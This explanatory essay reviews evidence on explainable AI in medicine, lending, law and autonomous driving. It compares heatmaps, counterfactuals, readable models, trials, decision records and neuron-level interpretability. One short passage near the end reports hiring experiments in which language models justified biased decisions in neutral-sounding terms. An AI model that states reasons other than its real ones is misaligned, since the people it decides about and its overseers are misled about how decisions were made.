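Good studies of any kind are scarce. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it assessed, or 15.7 percent. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps highly for trust and ease of understanding, but a survey can't show whether the heatmaps improved diagnoses.

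Another of the eight studies did measure accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, and to 88.5 percent when the heatmap was added. The last increase wasn't statistically significant and equals one more scan read correctly for every five surgeons. Some of it might come from looking at the scans again, since the surgeons saw the heatmap last.

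### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best-known test that included wrong advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

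Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with heatmap | +4.4 points |
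| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, and that gain could have been due to chance. The clinicians had evidence of the fault but mostly didn't act on it. However, a highlighted patch of bone is an unclear sign that a model relies on age. A sentence such as "this score is high because the patient is over 80" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

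*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked when an AI recommended unsafe treatment. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, examined a mannequin, and told a nurse how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give over the next hour. The doctor then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and could change the prescription. In a pilot, other doctors had agreed with the researchers 93 percent of the time about which recommendations were unsafe.

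The doctors gave unsafe recommendations more attention than safe ones, but they didn't look appreciably longer at the explanations. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness also didn't match how much they had looked at it. They seem to have recognized an odd dose from their own knowledge, without turning to the explanation to find out why it was odd. The study was small, but it is a good reason not to rely on doctors' own ratings of explanations.

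Another kind of test keeps the AI's advice the same but makes the explanation wrong. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses for 10 cases, first alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with a faulty explanation as well. The researchers had shuffled which contributions went with which patient facts, and they didn't tell the clinicians.

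The same test would suit neuron labels. If doctors make the same decisions with shuffled labels as with true ones, the content of the labels isn't helping them. The insulin researchers had experts remove any shuffled explanation that might fit a rare but real case, so the remaining faults were easier to spot than a plausible false label would be. They also combined accuracy and confidence into one score, but an auditor should report these separately, because a doctor who is more confident in a wrong dose is more dangerous.

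### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Explanations that name the features behind a decision are closer to neuron roles than heatmaps are. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that named the features behind its diagnosis in terms dermatologists use and marked their location on the skin. In the study, 116 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions unaided, then with the AI's answer alone, and then with its reasons too.

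The AI's reasons increased the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not significantly improve accuracy beyond what the AI's answer had already achieved. The dermatologists also tended to trust the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own, although a doctor and a network can agree on a reason and both be wrong.

Named findings may help more when people can check them. In the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, correcting findings was associated with better answers about sparrows, which people could see, but not about emails, where the findings were more subjective. A label like "ragged border" is therefore more useful if the screen also shows the doctor the border it refers to.

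These results also suggest that a label for a proper medical feature, such as a ragged border, may add little because a dermatologist can already see it. Labels for improper features could be more useful. Few doctors would guess that a network had ruled out melanoma because of a plaster, but anyone who learned this would know to distrust the answer. A trial of neuron labels should therefore include cases where the labels show why the network is wrong, and count how many of these errors doctors catch.

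### What a refused applicant can do with a reason

A doctor can check an explanation by examining the patient, but a refused applicant may have only the refusal letter. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman who is told that she has "insufficient credit history" but can't verify the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The paper calls this "explanation without evidence" and argues that applicants also need access to the evidence, somewhere to bring a challenge, clear standards and an effective remedy.

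Lawyers who have studied the technical methods are also doubtful. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, found that each area of European law they examined requires explanations with different properties. Current methods did not fully meet these requirements, especially that an explanation be correct and include an estimate of its own certainty. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented several methods to legal scholars but could not conclude that any of them complied with the GDPR. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

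*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that lets a lender comply on paper without helping the applicant. An applicant might learn that being 55 contributed 40 percent towards a refusal, which is hard to interpret and impossible to act on. In Górski's earlier research, even lawyers struggled with explanations that highlighted passages of text, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

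Górski's alternative is justification, based on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, but not the "neuron firing patterns" behind the ruling. The judge also can't simply say that an expert witness decided the matter. Similarly, a bank that uses a credit score should tell the applicant which facts it relied on, which rules and contract terms apply, and why these led to a refusal.

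This is a strong argument against sending applicants a list of neurons, but if a justification doesn't have to match what the network computed, a dishonest lender can write a respectable one for a refusal that depended on a postcode. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a lender would also need to show that its justification is true. Górski accepts that engineers can use technical explanations to look for bugs and biases. They could use the same evidence to check the justification before the lender sends it.

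*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more hopeful about the technical methods. It identifies the properties the AI Act requires of an explanation and ranks the methods by how well they match. It also notes that a legal explanation may be written for an average customer rather than for each person, which answers part of Górski's complaint. But the ranking is based on a theoretical comparison of properties, and an average customer might still be unable to use the top-ranked method.

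### Why an explanation may not show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even an applicant who understands an explanation perfectly may be unable to use it to prove a mistake.

They start from the lender's goal, which is to refuse people who won't repay. The lender can't know who will repay, so it refuses anyone whose chance of repaying, given the facts on file, is too low. It doesn't know that chance exactly either, so it uses a model's estimate. They call a decision "epistemically" wrong if the true chance would have led to the opposite decision.

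A counterfactual explanation can't establish whether a refusal was correct. Suppose the invented lender's network refuses an applicant with a score of 0.5 for missed payments at 40 percent of the credit limit, but would approve the same applicant at 39 percent. The applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same answer. If that is right, the network has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might be the approval at 39 percent, in which case the refusal was correct.

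Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, which most people would find absurd. At most, this proves that the model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to the applicant, and the error may be too small to change any decision. Anchors, which finds conditions under which a decision almost always stays the same, can prove that a similar person got the wrong decision, but not that this applicant did. Since most models make some errors, a lender has little reason to reverse a refusal on such evidence.

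They propose three kinds of evidence that would give the lender a reason:

- **Equally good models disagree.** Suppose the lender trains 20 networks in the same way, with similar accuracy, and 12 refuse the applicant while eight approve. If refusal is correct, a network picked at random has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. If approval is correct, the chance is 60 percent. Either way it is at least 40 percent. This assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the network it used.
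- **The data are wrong.** An applicant uses 60 percent of the credit limit and has a score of 0.5 for missed payments, but the missed payments belong to someone with the same name. Correcting the score to 0 raises the network's output from 0.27 to 0.56, so the lender should approve the loan.
- **The model left something out.** A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts that the detection software never considered. This evidence can be powerful, but the software can't weigh it, so the student has to persuade a person.

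To obtain this evidence, applicants would need to see their data, learn how often comparable models disagree, and try other inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give applicants these rights. They acknowledge that lenders will object to the cost and the risk of revealing trade secrets.

They expect methods that study a network's internals to have the same limitation, though they don't analyse any such methods. They seem to be right about neuron labels, because learning that a neuron responds to heavy use of credit, and that it caused the refusal, doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

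### When the reason is the complaint

Their argument deliberately leaves out discrimination, where an applicant doesn't have to show that the prediction was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that a counterfactual can be enough in such cases. A rejected job applicant who learns "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" has a strong reason to demand a review. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence that should trigger a review, which they distinguish from evidence that should overturn a decision.

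Sometimes the counterfactual alone doesn't prove a case. Employers that used a personality test turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs. A discrimination claim required that he would have got an interview with a better score. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the score and didn't affect his ability to do the work.

Applicants also need the right counterfactual, and an employer has little incentive to provide it. A model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a non-white man. Checking each characteristic separately would miss this. With five characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar.

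Even then, an applicant can't test the effect of changing their race if the model has no input for it. Evidence from inside the network could help. Suppose an auditor found a direction in the network that tracked ethnic origin through postcodes, and removing it changed one applicant's refusal to an approval. That applicant would have grounds for a review, provided the auditor first showed that the edit had not also removed legitimate information about the applicant's finances.

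### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can also make people less likely to challenge a decision. In a study described in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

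On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to people feeling that they were treated with respect.

Fewer appeals are welcome if the rulings are correct, but an explanation does harm when it persuades the loser to accept a wrong ruling. A court or lender that tests its explanations should therefore include decisions it knows to be wrong and check whether people still challenge them. Little research follows real cases this far. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected an individual whose case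 had gone through it.

### Relying on a human reviewer

A trained employee might catch errors that applicants miss. The EU's GDPR encourages such review by restricting decisions made without meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to that restriction.

Some financial regulators doubt that a human reviewer is much of a safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. On this view, a bank is still responsible for its decisions even if an employee approves each one.

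Górski describes how officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal relied on opaque risk assessments because the "computer said so", which contributed to discrimination against families.

Even a conscientious reviewer can make a fairly accurate system worse. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33 percent of the wrong findings and 5 percent of the right ones. At those rates, a reviewer who checked 1,000 findings, 50 of them wrong, would correct about 17 errors and introduce about 48. Trained staff should do better, but a bank can't know how much better without testing them.

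A supervisor could test a reviewer by asking the bank to slip cases with known errors into the reviewer's workload, then comparing how often the reviewer overturns wrong decisions and correct ones. Running the test with and without neuron-level explanations would show whether the explanations help. The number of decisions a reviewer overturns isn't a good test, because it doesn't show whether those decisions were wrong.

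When a person reviews the model's recommendation, the decision also becomes harder to contest. Huang and Grote point out that the applicant then needs to know how the reviewer used the recommendation as well as how the model produced it.

### Putting a neuron-level finding into words

The same finding needs a different form for each reader. The examples below are invented.

| Reader | What the reader must decide | Usable form of the finding |
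|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Whether to follow this recommendation | "The plaster beside the mole strongly affected this result. Without it, the software would have suggested melanoma." |
| Applicant | Whether to challenge the refusal or change something and reapply | "We recorded two missed payments, in March and April. Without them, we would have approved you. Tell us if the record is wrong." |
| Bank's reviewer | Whether to overturn this decision | "A unit that tracks certain postcodes changed this result. Assess the application without using the address." |
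| Bank supervisor or certification body | Whether the firm has the model under control | The tests of the unit's label, the share of decisions that change without the unit in each group of people, and the results under other reasonable settings |

The doctor and the applicant need a fact they can check and a statement of how much it mattered to the decision. They don't need to hear about a neuron. The reviewer needs to know that something improper affected the case, and only the supervisor needs the technical evidence.

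Each sentence in the table claims more than the neuron's label does, so it needs its own test. For example, the lender should run the application again without the two missed payments before sending the letter.

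## Choosing between neuron roles and other ways to justify a decision

Several ways of justifying a decision don't depend on neuron roles, and most are cheaper than labelling neurons and testing the labels. For example, a lender can rerun an application with two missed payments removed to see whether the decision changes. An organisation should know what these alternatives offer before it pays for an audit of neuron roles.

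### Using a model that people can read

The most direct alternative is to avoid opaque networks. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should come from models that people can understand, and that explaining a "black box" afterwards is a poor substitute.

Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, because if it matched the model on every input, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

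An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores from race even though COMPAS never used race.

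Neuron labels avoid part of this problem, because an ablation tests the network itself rather than a copy. But a label is also simpler than the behaviour it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs.

Rudin's best-known evidence that readable models can be accurate is a list of three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are:

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences
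- any age, with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for anyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This comparison is a weak test, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may be less accurate than a good neural network. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable and complex machine-learning models predicted reoffending about equally well.

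A program called CORELS found the list by minimising this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short lists also make clerical mistakes less likely. If staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries.

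Rudin suggests that accurate readable models are common because many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. In the FICO challenge that produced the two-layer additive risk model, Rudin found no difference in performance between readable models and black boxes.

A readable model can be large. A lender could refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred rules, such as "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". Rudin points out that one matching rule is enough to explain a refusal. The lender should still list every rule that the applicant meets, because someone who hears about only one could fix that problem and be refused again under another rule.

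Readable models can also be unfair. The arrest rules treat young men differently from young women, but anyone who reads the rules can see this.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. An auditor can ask for that comparison now, before spending anything on analysing neurons.

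### Readable models for images and text

For images, Rudin recommends a different design, the prototype network, which compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. To identify a sparrow, it might compare the bird's head and throat with those of sparrows in the training photographs. It then multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds the results to get the score for that species. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they aren't a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

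But ordinary network layers still calculate the similarity. A dermatologist might see that the network matched a patch of skin to an earlier melanoma, but not whether the match was based on the mole's colour or an ink mark beside it. Finding out would take further tests, possibly including tests of individual units.

Of the other readable designs covered earlier, concept bottleneck models matched an ordinary network on knee X-rays but did worse on bird images, and the insurance model lost about eight points of accuracy on accident reports. Rudin's claim about accuracy is therefore more convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files, than for images and text.

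*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to critics like Rudin that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. That is possible, but in the experiments in the previous section, doctors were little more accurate with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. A hospital should therefore ask for evidence that the vendor's particular explanations help doctors.

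### Stating what would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that people can get a useful explanation without anyone looking inside the model. For example, a lender could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns which fact mattered, can dispute it if it is wrong, and knows what to aim for. The Court of Justice has since suggested that this type of explanation might be enough under the GDPR.

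To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the person's data, minimising:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered version, f(x′) is the network's output for it, and y′ is the output the person wants. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance d measures how much the data had to change:

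d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much fact k usually varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people differ widely on that fact. This distance also favours answers that change only a few facts, because such answers are easier to explain.

The invented lender's network refused applicant A, who used 90 percent of their credit limit and scored 0.5 on missed payments. The table compares two changes that would have led to approval, using two invented groups of customers to calculate the distance.

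| Change | Distance if credit use varies more (MAD 0.2 for credit use, 0.1 for missed payments) | Distance if missed payments vary more (MAD 0.1 for credit use, 0.3 for missed payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut credit use to just under 40% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Cut credit use to just under 65% and clear all missed payments | 6.3 | 4.2 |

Both statements are true of A, but which one counts as closest depends on the other customers. The closest change may not be the easiest for A. Rudin points out that one applicant may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender rarely knows which is easier for a given applicant. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals for this reason. They also suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a certain time, since the lender might otherwise replace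 the model before the applicant has made the change.

A counterfactual can sometimes reveal discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They calculated which changes to these inputs would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. The calculation changed only the exam score for the three white students, but it changed both the exam score and race for the two Black students, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

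The counterfactual explanations for the white students didn't mention race, although they came from the same network. So a counterfactual that leaves out race isn't evidence that race didn't matter.

A true counterfactual also doesn't show that the lender's rule is lawful. Suppose a lender requires an income of £45,000 in one postcode and £35,000 everywhere else. An applicant from the first postcode who is told only that £45,000 would have been enough can't know that the threshold is lower elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and think that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias.

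A counterfactual is nearly always better than a neuron's role for a loan refusal letter, because the applicant can check it and act on it. It is a poor choice for a regulator who wants to know whether the lender should be using the rule behind the refusal.

### Relying on trials

Doctors often accept a treatment because trials show that it works, even if nobody knows how. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London applies the same reasoning to medical AI. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) explains his argument and then criticises it.

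Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that this was wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If one classifier finds 950 of 1,000 melanomas and a more readable one finds 900, a hospital that chooses the second will miss 50 more cancers.

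The usual objection is that a model can succeed in a trial by relying on a spurious feature. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that responded to the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word could help the network predict disease. Those predictions would count as successes in a trial at the same hospital.

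Testing the network in hospitals with different equipment could expose the problem. But a trial can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if it includes enough patients who have the feature or the disease but not both. Evidence about the network's units could suggest which patients to include.

Outcomes can also confirm a prediction that would be dangerous to act on. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, discusses a model that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. The prediction is correct under current practice, but a hospital that used it to give these patients less care could kill some of them.

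Defenders of trials can fairly reply that the hospital had tested a prediction and should have run a separate trial before using it for a different decision. But that trial would put patients at risk, and anyone who could read the model might have noticed the problem beforehand.

A lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records contain no direct evidence of wrongful refusals. Repayment figures also don't show whether a rule was lawful or why the lender refused a particular applicant.

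Hatherley and colleagues add that an accurate system won't help patients if doctors ignore it. Suppose doctors are right 80 percent of the time on their own. One system is right 95 percent of the time, but doctors follow it only half the time because they don't understand it. Another is right 90 percent of the time, and doctors follow it in nine cases out of ten. If doctors follow good and bad advice equally often, they will be right 87.5 percent of the time with the first system and 89 percent with the second.

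The case for trials still holds, but this is a good reason for them to test doctors and software together, and to measure what happens to patients as well as the software's accuracy. Blackman, reviewing the wider debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### Keeping a record of each decision

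An examiner can't check a decision without knowing which system made it. A decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

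Suppose the invented lender's network gives an applicant a score of 0.56, and the lender refuses the loan because it has temporarily raised its pass mark from 0.5 to 0.6. A year later, an examiner who has only the application and the score would think the refusal was a mistake.

A useful record would contain:

- the data as the organisation received them, and any corrections or missing values it filled in
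- the exact version of the model, with a stored copy
- the settings, the threshold and any rules applied to the model's output
- for a language model, the prompt and any documents it retrieved
- what the human reviewer saw, what they changed and when
- the explanation the person received.

An examiner can use this record to answer most of the questions in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017). The paper says an explanation should answer at least one of three: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases got different results. The examiner can answer the second by rerunning the stored model with one fact changed. Comparing two people's records, and swapping their data one fact at a time, helps with the third.

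Keeping records takes fewer resources than the other measures, but records are the hardest to replace later. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual must come from the model as it was when it made the decision. An ablation must also be run on that version, so a company that wants to rely on neuron roles in a dispute must keep the old network as well as its records.

### Whether to explain reasons or mechanisms

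Zerilli argues that people should be able to judge an automated decision much as they judge a human one. When a council bans tall buildings, residents consider the reasons it gives, such as protecting a park, without asking for scans of the councillors' brains.

Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often predict a complicated system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, the easiest way to anticipate a chess computer's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. In Zerilli's view, an explanation in these terms is often enough to judge a decision, as long as it is brief and reliably predicts what the system will do. One network that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. The explanation "it takes snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out the network's neurons, but it is enough to show that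 the network's reason was bad.

Zerilli therefore disagrees with Rudin. Suppose an explanation cites race, but the model actually used age and criminal history. Zerilli accepts that the explanation would be partly misleading, but still finds it valuable if it predicts the scores. Such an explanation may be enough for a researcher studying unequal treatment, but it is unlikely to meet the Court of Justice's "actually applied" standard.

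Zerilli also assumes that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the classifiers he had in mind, but employers can't assume that a language model's stated reasons are its real ones. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, the models justified biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms.

Kästner and Crook are more concerned with safety than with whether a single decision was justified, so they want engineers to know how a network's parts work together.

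Their main example is a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The group spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Researchers found that its first units respond to simple edges, which later units combine into lines and then into curves. They tested this account on photographs and on artificial shapes with different colours and fills. They then built a replacement with weights set by hand to match the account, and it responded much like the original.

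Rebuilding a mechanism is a stricter test than switching it off, because an explanation that leaves out an important step will produce a replacement that doesn't work. But detecting curves is much simpler than deciding what a picture shows. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that this research takes a lot of time and money and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations when a system malfunctions, when engineers want to control or improve it, or when it relies on a correlation that nobody understands. But it is hard to know in time that a deeper explanation is needed. Someone told that CLIP "recognises apples by how they look" could have predicted its answers on ordinary photographs of apples, but not on the apple labelled "phone". Zerilli's standard is therefore a reasonable starting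 point for explaining individual decisions that people can challenge, such as a borrower appealing a loan decision. Kästner and Crook have the better argument about systems that must not fail the first time, such as those whose mistakes could kill a pedestrian.

### A loan, a mole and a pedestrian

**For a loan refusal**, the lender should first train a readable model, such as the two-layer additive risk model, and compare it with a network on the same past applicants. If the network is no more accurate, the lender should use the readable model. Refusal letters should give the principal reasons and at least one counterfactual. The lender should also keep full records and compare refusal rates between groups.

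Labelling neurons would add almost nothing to the readable model, whose parts already have names. If the network is clearly more accurate and the lender decides to use it, an audit of its neurons could reveal a combination of inputs that acts as a proxy for ethnic origin.

For a skin cancer classifier, the main evidence should be a trial in several clinics that measures how many melanomas doctors find and miss when they use the software. If a prototype network or a concept bottleneck model is about as accurate as the ordinary network, the developer should include it in the trial, because doctors may make better use of it.

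Neuron roles would help the developer decide which photographs to include in the test. The melanoma audit found units that responded to rulers, plasters and red skin. A random sample might contain no melanomas next to a plaster, so the developer would have to look for some. If the classifier missed them, the developer could retrain it and repeat the test on new photographs. Doctors would need a warning about plasters only if the problem remained.

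A car with a pedestrian detector has to brake within a fraction of a second, so an explanation can't help anyone at that moment. Someone injured by a badly designed product may not need one afterwards either. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that US product liability law lets injured people recover damages without showing how the manufacturer reached its design decision. The most important evidence therefore comes from the simulations, track tests and supervised driving that the manufacturer carries out before it sells the car. The car should also store its sensor data, its software version and the detector's output, so that investigators can reconstruct a crash.

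Even large tests contain few examples of rare situations. If one encounter in 100,000 involves someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, a million encounters will include about ten. A detector that missed half of those people would add only about five misses to the total.

Neuron roles could add the most here. If engineers found that the units used to detect pedestrians responded strongly to crossings or to an upright walking posture, they could stage hundreds of tests with people in other places and positions. Kästner and Crook's examples come from image classifiers, not pedestrian detectors, so the manufacturer would have to show that the method finds real faults in its own network. If the engineers found no suspicious units, the manufacturer would still need just as many road tests.
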